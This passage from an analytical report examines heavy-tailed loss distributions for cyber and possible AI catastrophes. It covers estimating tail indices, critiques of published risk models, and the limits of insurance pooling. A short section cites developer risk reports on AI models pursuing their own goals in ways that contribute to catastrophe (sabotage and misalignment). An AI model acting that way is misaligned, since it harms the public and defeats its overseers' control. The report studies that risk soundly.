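Chen and Wang argue that analysts should allow for an infinite mean whenever they can't rule it out. An infinite mean can have an ordinary cause. Their simplest example is the reciprocal of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose the damage from an accident is inversely proportional to the remaining safety margin, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For large x, the probability that the damage exceeds x is then proportional to 1/x, so α is exactly 1 and the mean is infinite.

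However, the table can't be used to estimate what share of all perils have infinite means, because Chen and Wang went looking for examples and call their list an illustration. Some of the individual estimates are also imprecise. In Moscadelli's banking study, six of the eight indices were below 1, but only two were significantly so. The earthquake range comes from seismic theory and includes both finite and infinite means. For pandemics, the 95% interval calculated earlier from Cirillo and Taleb's estimate ran from about 0.4 to 1.7.

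The nuclear estimates of α are among the lowest. At α = 0.65, accidents ten times as costly are only about 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds more than twice as much to the expected cost as the one before. But there have been few serious nuclear accidents, and estimating α from a handful of large losses has the problems described in the previous section.

### Cyber losses in dollars and in records

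The record of cyber attacks is much longer. Chen and Wang take their range partly from *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019), which uses cyber losses drawn from a database of operational losses. A later paper, *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023), gives higher figures. It uses three databases: Advisen, which gathers public reports of cyber incidents; SAS OpRisk, which covers operational losses above $100,000; and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which counts stolen or exposed records. It separates malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors.

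| Database and type of incident | Unit | Observations in the tail | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | dollars | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | dollars | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | dollars | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | dollars | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| Advisen, malicious | accounts | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
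| Clearinghouse, malicious | records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Clearinghouse, negligent | records | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that most kinds of cyber loss have no finite mean. This is well supported for records, but three of the four intervals for dollar losses include 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean.

Records and dollars can have different tail indices because a breach of ten times as many records need not cost ten times as much. Suppose the cost grows as the number of records to the power g. The cost then exceeds x when the number of records exceeds a constant times x^(1/g), so

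α for cost = (α for records)/g.

An index of 0.43 for records and 0.90 for dollars would be consistent if g were about 0.48, meaning that ten times as many records cost about three times as much. The two figures come from different databases, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that records can have an infinite mean while money has a finite one.

The dollar figures also depend on which losses become public. Advisen had a known dollar loss for fewer than one in twenty malicious incidents. Eling and colleagues checked for selection bias by comparing incidents just before and after American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They found no clear change in the losses or the size of the victims. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only breaches of personal data.

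### Whether a finite-mean curve fits as well

A power law is one of several distributions that can describe very uneven losses. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, a 2020 report on ten years of Advisen data, found that the losses "neatly fit a lognormal distribution", which has a finite mean.

We can test this against the summary figures that Eling and colleagues give for 2,476 malicious incidents in Advisen. The median loss was $150,000, and a quarter of the losses were above $1.11 million. A lognormal distribution with the same median and upper quartile has a standard deviation of about 3 on the log scale. Its mean is about $12 million, and the average recorded loss was $17.8 million. In a large sample from this distribution, the Hill estimator would give about 0.85 if it used the same share of losses as the largest 87, and about 0.77 for the largest 156. The actual Hill estimates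 were 0.84 and 0.76. (The table above uses a different estimator, which Eling and colleagues found to be less biased.)

So for malicious incidents, a distribution with a finite mean predicts the same estimates that suggested an infinite mean. For negligent incidents, however, a lognormal distribution implies a Hill estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 from the largest 34 losses, while the data gave 0.55, so the tail looks heavier than lognormal.

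Other researchers are split too. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, say that the mean of cyber losses is typically infinite, and they had to modify a standard score for comparing forecasts because it requires a finite mean. They also found that grouping incidents by the usual types often forecast severity no better than grouping them at random, so knowing an incident's type does little to rule out extreme losses. But they used Advisen data, as Eling and colleagues did, so the two studies aren't independent. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints to the Gendarmerie, a French police force, and found a finite expected loss, though such complaints may miss the largest corporate losses.

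### Cyber catastrophes and cyber kittens

Most of these incidents hit a single organisation. An AI catastrophe would be more like an event that hits many at once, and few such events are on record. A recent catalogue lists 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, only six of them in the last decade. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the shortage by adding smaller events of the same kind. It calls an event a cyber cat if it costs at least $1 billion and a cyber kitten if it costs less, and it assumes that both come from one distribution.

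The researchers started with insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini, a language model, to classify each claim from its description as either a one-off or part of a wider event. They kept only events with at least two victims, which left more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 of the labels by hand, they found four mistakes.

The claims didn't measure the full economic loss, because insurers don't cover losses below the deductible or above the limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore ranked events by the number of organisations that claimed, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. The four known catastrophes in the period were the attacks on MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK Global, and the faulty CrowdStrike software update. CDK Global ranked seventh and the other three took the top three places,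 so the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost.

Henderson and colleagues then fitted a power law to the victim counts and tested the fit. They generated many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, refitted a power law to each, and counted how often the artificial data lay further from their own fit than the real data did from theirs. This happened 52% of the time, above the usual 10% threshold for considering a power law plausible. They also fitted a lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff, and repeated the comparison on 10,000 resampled data sets. Both alternatives fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were far from significant. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

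The fitted exponent of the probability density was 1.74, so the tail index α is 0.74, and the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of 10^0.74, or 5.5, each time the size rises tenfold. The abstract gives a range of five to seven for this factor, which corresponds to α between 0.70 and 0.85. The mean is infinite for every α in that range.

Extrapolating from the fit, Henderson and colleagues expect an event as large as MOVEit about every 4 years, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. They take MOVEit's cost to be $2 billion, so the 206-year event would cost $200 billion, or $100 billion to $250 billion allowing for uncertainty. Because five natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $100 billion, Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber catastrophes are a more acceptable risk for insurers than their reputation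 suggests.

### How a risk can look manageable with an infinite mean

The 206-year figure measures how often losses pass $200 billion, and it would be finite for any α. The expected cost also depends on how far losses go beyond $200 billion. At α = 0.74, half of the events that pass $200 billion also pass $510 billion, and the average loss among all events that pass $200 billion is infinite. Henderson and colleagues call $200 billion an upper bound, but events exceed it once in 206 years on average.

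With this fit, each tenfold band of losses adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected cost as the band below it. We assume one event above $2 billion every 4.2 years and count only the part of each loss above $2 billion. If no event can cost more than $200 billion, the expected cost is about $4 billion a year. It rises to $29 billion if the maximum loss is $100 trillion, and to $172 billion if the maximum is $80 quadrillion. An insurer that caps its payments can reasonably call the risk manageable, but a government that bears the remaining losses faces a much larger expected cost, which depends mostly on the maximum loss.

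The 206-year figure is very uncertain. It is an average over the 10,000 resampled fits, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Expected cost depends on the average annual probability, and averaging return periods instead makes the risk look smaller. If the true return period were equally likely to be 50 or 362 years, the average return period would be 206 years, but the average annual probability would be 1 in 88.

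Another reason to doubt the fit is that it implies about one event since 1998 costing at least ten times MOVEit's estimated $1 billion, while the catalogue of cyber catastrophes contains nine. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in the catalogue occurred between 1998 and 2004. If so, the frequency of large events has changed a great deal within 30 years, which makes a 206-year forecast hard to trust, since it could be too low or too high.

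The infinite mean is at least as uncertain as the return period, because it assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. By the formula for records and dollars, the mean cost is finite if ten times as many victims raise the cost less than 5.5-fold. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. They also suggest that people's reactions limit the damage. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that had heard about it switched off their computers before it could reach them. Such reactions would make very large events rarer than a pure power law predicts, but we can't tell from the data at what size this effect begins, since the cutoff model and the pure power law fit about equally well.

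Researchers can avoid estimating the tail by modelling particular disasters. Eling, Elvedi and Falco did this for six extreme cyber scenarios and, according to Henderson and colleagues, estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes the losses as generally insurable, with significant uncertainty. A list of scenarios always gives a finite estimate because it leaves out anything worse than its worst scenario.

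### Whether these perils resemble AI

Some of these perils differ from AI because they have physical limits. An earthquake releases the strain on one fault, and a reactor accident can spread only the radioactive material on the site. Software has no comparable limit on where it can do damage, since a flaw in one widely used program can harm all its users on the same day. Cyber catastrophes and pandemics are therefore closer to what people fear from AI, while banks' operational losses may be a fair guide to losses from AI agents that make expensive mistakes at work.

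Even cyber losses are an imperfect guide to AI losses. The costliest of the four catastrophes in Henderson and colleagues' data was the CrowdStrike outage, at $1.7 billion, while catastrophes in the running example start at $10 billion. Applying their fit to AI means extending it far beyond the data and assuming that α is the same for losses with a different cause. The reactions that limited NotPetya might also work less well against an AI system that could anticipate them.

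AI is also changing cyber risk. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, with no clear increase in the size of losses, but their data end before the recent advances in AI. The BIS, which serves the world's central banks, wrote in June 2026 that the effect of the newest models depends on whether attackers or defenders use them better. A director at CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, was more worried and told the trade publication Artemis that AI lets attackers disrupt a business sooner after breaking in, sometimes before anyone can detect and contain the attack.

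An analyst can still use this evidence without treating AI as another kind of cyber risk. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that AI losses have the same tail as cyber losses, and an even chance that the cyber tail index is about 0.8. That gives a 10% chance that α is about 0.8 for AI. If α is otherwise 1.5, the $500 million programme is worth buying under either ceiling. If the analyst puts the chance that the tails are the same at only one in fifty, the chance that α is about 0.8 for AI falls to 1%, and the programme isn't worth its price under either ceiling.

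## What models and records of AI harm say about the tail

An analyst who borrows a tail index from cyber attacks has to guess how likely AI losses are to share it. A model or record of AI losses could replace that guess. Researchers have recently published a few such models, and an insurance company has started counting AI incidents.

### A power law from a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, treats a catastrophe as a sudden jump. Some measurable property of an AI system, x, such as how far its behaviour departs from what people intended, stays near zero while a control parameter c is below a threshold. Above the threshold the system jumps to a new state, and the damage is x^p. Perrier leaves open what c measures, and suggests the computing power used in training, the system's autonomy or the strength of attempts to break its safeguards.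 (Perrier's own symbol for c is α, which here already stands for the tail index.)

Write d for the distance of c past the threshold. Perrier allows x to follow either d^(−m), which is infinite at the threshold itself, or d^m, which is zero there. If it follows d^(−m), the damage is Y = A·d^(−mp) for some constant A, and

Y > y exactly when d < (A/y)^(1/(mp)).

Suppose c is about equally likely to fall anywhere just past the threshold. The probability that it falls within a short distance is then proportional to that distance, which gives

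P(Y > y) ≈ constant × y^(−1/(mp)).

This is a power law with α = 1/(mp). The mean is finite only if mp is below 1, and the variance only if mp is below 1/2. In Chen and Wang's example, where damage is inversely proportional to a safety margin, mp = 1.

Perrier mentions |x| and x² as possible damage functions, and m = 1/2 as a typical exponent. With that exponent, damage of |x| would give α = 2, with a finite mean and an infinite variance, while damage of x² would give α = 1 and an infinite mean. The paper has no data for choosing between them.

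Perrier also mistakenly matches the shape parameter ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution to 1/(mp). Since ξ is the reciprocal of the tail index, it should be mp on this branch. The mistake turns finite means into infinite ones and infinite means into finite ones.

| mp | Correct tail index α | Mean | α implied by ξ = 1/(mp) | Mean implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | finite | 0.5 | infinite |
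| 2/3 | 1.5 | finite | 0.67 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.5 | infinite | 2 | finite |

Perrier's worked example follows d^m instead. It describes the system by the curve V = x³ − cx, whose low point is the state where the system settles. That point is at x = √(c/3), which starts at zero at the threshold and grows smoothly. The damage is then A·d^(mp), and it is large only if c goes far beyond the threshold:

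P(Y > y) = P(d > (y/A)^(1/(mp))).

Here the tail comes from the control parameter. If d has a power-law tail with index κ, the damage has tail index κ/(mp), so ξ would be mp/κ and the match ξ = 1/(mp) is wrong on this branch too. If the tail of d is exponential, every moment of the damage is finite, and if c has a maximum, so does the damage.

Perrier's theorem mixes the two branches, d^(−m) and d^m. It equates the probability of damage above y with the probability that c is at least a distance η past the threshold, where η shrinks to zero as y grows. With d^(−m), η does shrink, but the worst damage comes from values of c closer to the threshold than η, so the inequality is reversed. With d^m, the inequality is correct, but η grows with y.

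Perrier concludes that developers might limit extreme outcomes by monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from the threshold. This would make large losses less likely, because they happen only when a parameter crosses the threshold. But if α is 1 or less, the expected cost stays infinite however rare crossings become.

The version with d^(−m) is a strange description of AI, since damage would be greatest when computing power c was just past the threshold and would fall as c rose further. The version with d^m is easier to believe, but to use it an analyst needs to know the tail of c, which is no easier to estimate than the tail of the losses.

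### Scenarios in place of records

Perrier's model needs a parameter that somebody can identify and measure, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible AI catastrophes. It takes its method from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate what an invented attack would cost them. One scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, specifies the street corner and the wind direction.

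For AI, an agency would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and write another scenario. Keeping the groups apart lets the underwriters give a frightening scenario a very low probability.

The mathematics is a compound Poisson process, in which catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ and each has an independent cost Z. The expected loss per year is

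λ × E[Z],

the frequency times the mean severity, as in the running example. An analyst who ignores the scenarios but would have noticed a fraction π of the risk anyway underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × E[Z]. With α = 1.5 and an expected cost of $300 million a year, someone who notices a quarter of the risk misses $225 million.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the mean severity is finite and, a far stronger assumption, that the moments come from a moment-generating function, E[e^(sZ)]. If this function is finite for some positive s, every moment of Z is finite, which rules out all power laws. The condition also rules out the lognormal distribution, even though its moments are all finite. They write that the framework can handle distributions with "massive extrema", but their proofs don't cover such distributions.

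Part of the appendix is easy to repair. It derives the mean from the slope of the moment-generating function at zero, and the variance from the slope and curvature there. Losses are never negative, so the function is finite for negative s, and its slope as s rises to zero gives the mean whenever the mean is finite. The curvature gives E[Z²], which is infinite for α at or below 2. The formula for the underestimate therefore still holds when the variance is infinite, but the formula for the error in the variance does not.

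This affects the decision rule. Another round of scenario writing is worthwhile if it costs no more than the sum of three benefits: better estimates, any preventive measures that the scenario suggests, and an option value. The value of better estimates is

D₁ × (error in the mean) + D₂ × (error in the variance),

where D₁ and D₂ are penalties and each error first goes through a function such as its square or absolute value. The variance of a year's losses is λ × E[Z²]. If that is infinite, any positive D₂ makes the penalty for not speculating infinite. The rule then compares one round with the next by subtracting infinity from infinity, which gives no answer.

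A ceiling on losses makes the rule usable again, but the result depends on the ceiling. At α = 1.5, raising the ceiling from $100 trillion to $80 quadrillion increases the expected cost by less than 1% but the variance about 28-fold. If the penalty uses squared errors, the variance term increases about 800-fold.

Setting D₂ to zero is a better repair because the remaining rule needs only a finite mean. The proof that there is a best round to stop at also still works if the number of rounds is limited, since the largest of several losses can't exceed their sum. But this repair removes the support for one of the paper's recommendations. Carpenter and colleagues argue for detailed scenarios because underwriters can estimate the costs of such scenarios more precisely, and the model includes this benefit only in the D₂ term. An agency could still justify the detail by the preventive measures it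 reveals, or could penalize errors by their mean absolute deviation, which is finite whenever the mean is.

The underwriters would still have to estimate the mean, and their estimate would depend largely on their judgements about the tail. Suppose the agency writes five scenarios, each ten times as costly as the one before, and the underwriters' probabilities follow a power law.

| Cost of scenario | Yearly chance, α = 1.5 | Adds to expected cost | Yearly chance, α = 0.8 | Adds to expected cost |
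|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 3,200 | $32 million | 1 in 630 | $158 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 1 in 4,000 | $251 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 3.2 million | $3 million | 1 in 25,000 | $398 million |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $1 million | 1 in 160,000 | $631 million |
| Total | | $146 million | | $1.5 billion |

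The largest single difference between the totals comes from the yearly chance the underwriters assign to a $100 trillion catastrophe, either 1 in 160,000 or 1 in 100 million. Their experience of terrorism and hurricanes gives them little basis for choosing between these estimates. A sixth scenario would add $1 billion to the total at α = 0.8 and about $300,000 at α = 1.5.

Carpenter and colleagues warn against a naive regulator who assigns an infinite loss to one imagined event and concludes that AI can't be worth having. In the α = 0.8 columns, every scenario has a finite loss, but the total would still grow without limit as the agency added more scenarios.

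They also assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero in dollars. Tenfold errors in either direction don't cancel out this way, because overestimating a $1 trillion loss tenfold adds $9 trillion, while underestimating it tenfold subtracts only $0.9 trillion.

### Incidents per unit of use

Some AI losses have already happened, though none on this scale. In their work on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues describe an attempt by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to find out whether AI goes wrong more or less often for a given amount of use. The company combined four series into an index of incidents:

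- incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage and voluntary reports
- OpenAI's figures on content notices, moderation and reports to a child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and similar reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI

A second index measures use. It averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, which counts twice.

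The incident index rose from 1 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2025, while the use index rose from 1 to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions the company recalculated with one or two series left out. The exception omitted both the incident database and the lawsuits, which left only company figures with little data for 2023.

These checks show that no single series drives the result, but they don't show that the index measures harm. The index combines actual harms, attempts that safeguards stopped, and claims that no court has decided. The AI Incident Database probably misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. The only comparison within one company is also much less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better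 detection could explain part of the growth in the moderation figures. Trout and colleagues call the evidence directional and say that it provides no information about the distribution of losses.

They think the worst incidents are getting worse. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits, which might each settle for millions or tens of millions.

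Trout and colleagues call these signs of "thickening tails", but the worst loss can grow without any change in the tail index α. The largest of n losses is typically proportional to n^(1/α), so a 3.8-fold rise in incidents would by itself make the largest about 2.4 times as large at α = 1.5 and 5.3 times as large at α = 0.8. The growth from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is much greater, but losses can also grow because businesses start using AI for more valuable work. If every loss becomes a thousand times larger, so does the worst loss, and α stays the same. The cases are also memorable examples, which may not be the largest losses of their years.

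Testing whether the tail itself had thickened would require comparing large dollar losses with moderate ones at different dates, but all four incident series are counts. Many lawsuits settle out of court, and Trout and colleagues say public databases lack the detail insurers need for pricing. They propose a shared database that would include estimated losses. Even for cyber catastrophes, which have a longer record, Henderson and colleagues say that properly testing whether economic losses follow a power law would require many more events than the literature contains.

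Expected cost could easily rise while the incident rate falls. Even by the company's figures, total incidents nearly quadrupled. A fivefold rise in mean severity would cancel an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use. For a Pareto distribution with a fixed minimum, mean severity rises about fivefold if α falls from 1.5 to 1.07. If α falls to 1 or below, mean severity becomes infinite, and so does expected cost unless incidents are eliminated entirely.

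The tail also depends on whether losses include knock-on effects. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. If knock-on losses grow more than proportionally with direct losses, total losses have a heavier tail than direct ones. For example, if total losses grow as direct losses to the power 1.2, a tail index of 1.1 for direct losses becomes 0.92 for total losses.

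### Risk models with a built-in maximum

Other researchers estimate expected losses without waiting for a record of losses. The most developed method comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into scenarios. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. A computer then repeatedly draws random values for these quantities and combines them to produce a distribution of total damage.

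For damage, the method uses a PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a minimum a and a maximum b with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

The method chooses a and b to match the experts' intervals, so every loss distribution it produces has a finite mean and variance, whatever the experts believe about the tail. This ceiling comes from the middle of the distribution, unlike a physical ceiling such as the world's wealth.

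To see how much that can matter, suppose an analyst uses the same curve for the cost of individual catastrophes in the running example. The analyst sets both the minimum and the most likely cost at $10 billion, and chooses the maximum so that the curve's 95th percentile matches the true one.

| True tail index α | 95th percentile | Maximum of the fitted curve | Mean of the fitted curve | True mean |
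|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $74 billion | $151 billion | $34 billion | $30 billion |
| 1.1 | $152 billion | $326 billion | $63 billion | $110 billion |
| 1.01 | $194 billion | $419 billion | $78 billion | $1,010 billion |
| 0.8 | $423 billion | $926 billion | $163 billion | infinite |

The fitted curve slightly overstates the mean at α = 1.5 but understates it by a factor of 13 at α = 1.01. Under the true distribution with α = 1.1, one catastrophe in 42 costs more than $300 billion, compared with about 4 in a million under the fitted curve.

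Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' intervals describe uncertainty about the average, not the full range of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates total risk when the distribution has a fat tail. They advise modelling tail risks separately but don't give a method for it.

Their companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario in detail, and language models simulated experts for the rest. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected annual damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans, which is a reason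 for caution in using them to estimate tails. The report recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The method could reveal a tail index if researchers replaced the bounded curve. Its intended results have the form "an X% chance of more than $Y of damage a year", and two such statements determine the index between them:

α = ln(P₁/P₂)/ln(Y₂/Y₁).

A 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion would imply α = 1. With the bounded curve, the same calculation gives an α that rises without limit as the larger amount approaches the maximum loss. That rise reflects the choice of curve more than the risk from AI.

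Murray and colleagues also describe a coarser approach by Wisakanto and colleagues, which sorts risks into wide bands of severity and likelihood. Bands that wide would often hide whether the mean loss is finite. When losses become ten times larger, their probability falls about 6-fold at α = 0.8, where the mean is infinite, and about 32-fold at α = 1.5, where it is finite. An assessor using tenfold bands could reasonably record either drop as one step down the scale.

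*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI nascent compared with other safety-critical fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reports that researchers don't agree on what the state of the art is, although the European Union's code of practice calls on developers to use it. The paper also finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose system that people use in open-ended ways.

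### Developers' risk reports

AI developers know more about their systems than outside modellers do, and some now publish assessments of catastrophic risk. These mostly concern whether a catastrophe will happen, not how the losses would be distributed if it did. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own goals in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

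METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, used similar terms in its review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It treats misalignment more formally than the other two.

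No developer appears to have published a tail index for AI losses, or a loss distribution from which to calculate one. An analyst estimating the expected cost of human extinction needs a probability instead, and "very low" could describe a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. With the $80 quadrillion ceiling, the expected cost is $8 trillion a year at 1 in 10,000 and $80 billion a year at 1 in a million.

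## Whether insurers and governments can carry the tail

Anyone who insures AI losses has to hold enough money to pay them, even if the loss distribution is unknown. Insurers usually keep that amount manageable by pooling many independent risks. For power-law losses, pooling helps less as α falls, and at α = 1 it stops helping.

### Pooling independent losses

In a pool of n independent losses, the spread per loss shrinks at the same rate as the error in a sample average. That rate is n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite and n^(1/α − 1) when α is between 1 and 2.

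Insurers also care about extreme outcomes. Suppose 100 holders share 100 losses equally. A holder's share exceeds a very high amount x mainly when a single loss exceeds 100x. Any of the 100 losses could do this, and each is 100^(−α) times as likely to exceed 100x as to exceed x. Sharing therefore multiplies each holder's chance of losing more than x by about 100 × 100^(−α), or 100^(1−α).

| Tail index α | Spread per loss in a pool of 100, compared with one loss | Chance of an extreme loss, compared with holding one loss |
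|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 316% | 251% |

(Where the variance is infinite, "spread" means a width such as the range that contains the middle half of outcomes.)

Below α = 1, pooling makes extreme losses more likely for everyone who takes part. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved something stronger, which Chen and Wang describe. Take independent Pareto losses X₁ to Xₙ with the same minimum and the same α, at or below 1, and any shares w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Then

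P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X₁ > x) for every x.

So a share of the pool is at least as likely as a single whole loss to exceed any given threshold. For example, suppose two insurers each face a loss of at least $10 billion with α = 1. Each has a 50% chance of losing more than $20 billion and a 10% chance of losing more than $100 billion. If they split both losses equally, those chances rise to 64% and 11.5%.

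When the mean is finite, a share of the pool can't be more likely than a single loss to exceed every threshold. If it were, its mean would have to be higher, but the two means are the same.

The theorem doesn't depend on how much the holders dislike risk. Anyone who prefers a smaller loss to a larger one should refuse to pool. Chen and Wang also describe a model in which holders of such losses can trade them, and there the holders may swap entire losses but never share them.

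An insurer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by limiting what each policy pays. Payments then have a finite variance, so pooling enough independent policies works again, but someone other than the insurer must bear the losses above the limits.

### How much capital the tail requires

Regulators often base an insurer's capital on either value at risk, a loss the insurer should exceed only rarely, or expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that point. For a Pareto loss, expected shortfall is α/(α−1) times value at risk, whatever the threshold. The table applies this to a single catastrophe in the running example.

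| Tail index α | Loss that 1 catastrophe in 100 exceeds | Ratio | Average loss in those catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $63 billion | 1.7 | $105 billion |
| 1.5 | $215 billion | 3 | $646 billion |
| 1.1 | $658 billion | 11 | $7.2 trillion |
| 0.8 | $3.2 trillion | infinite | infinite |

An insurer with capital equal to the threshold could cover a third of the average loss that exceeds it at α = 1.5, and an eleventh at α = 1.1. Value at risk is finite even at α = 0.8, so a regulator who looked only at that measure could not tell that the mean was infinite. The sum of separate insurers' values at risk would also understate the capital they would need if they merged, because of the theorem above.

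*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. That money also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage.

### One defect, many policies

These pooling figures assume that losses are independent, but AI losses may not be. In their July 2026 blueprint for AI insurance, Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents. A defect at any of these companies could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

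Even a modest correlation between losses makes pooling much less effective. Suppose the variance is finite and the losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.1. The spread per policy in a pool of 100 is then 33% of a single policy's spread, compared with 10% if the losses were uncorrelated, and adding more policies cannot bring it below 32%.

Trout and colleagues give some reasons why a single defect might do less harm. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread. But losses can rise together without such a defect. Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, so its arrival changed the risk for almost everyone who insures software.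 A court ruling that widened developers' liability would also affect many policies at once.

When losses have an infinite mean, a stronger link between them can make the pool's tail lighter rather than heavier. Chen and Wang cite a result by Alink and colleagues that shows this for some forms of dependence. It makes sense at the extreme, because a share of perfectly correlated losses is the same as one whole loss, which by the theorem is better than a share of independent losses. This is of little help to an insurer, whose best option would still be not to pool at all.

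### Exclusions and small limits

In the United States, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a policy institute in Washington. The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer allowed to exclude AI will do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

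An exclusion leaves the policyholder with the whole loss. A new exclusion makes less difference for the largest catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure already. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

A few specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly, with limits of up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Insurers protect themselves from the tail by capping each claim and, in many cases, by excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models, which are the failures most likely to cause many claims at once.

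Policyholders have little chance of recovering those losses from the model's developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The limit has exceptions, notably for copyright claims, but where it applies, a customer that paid $1 million and lost $100 million would bear most of the loss or pass it on to its own customers.

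Some developers have considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to cover its own risks. A captive sets money aside, but unless it buys reinsurance, the company still bears the whole loss.

### A developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which operators of American nuclear plants insure one another. The mutual would pay claims up to the amount its members had committed, and the developer at fault would have to pay the rest, up to the point of bankruptcy.

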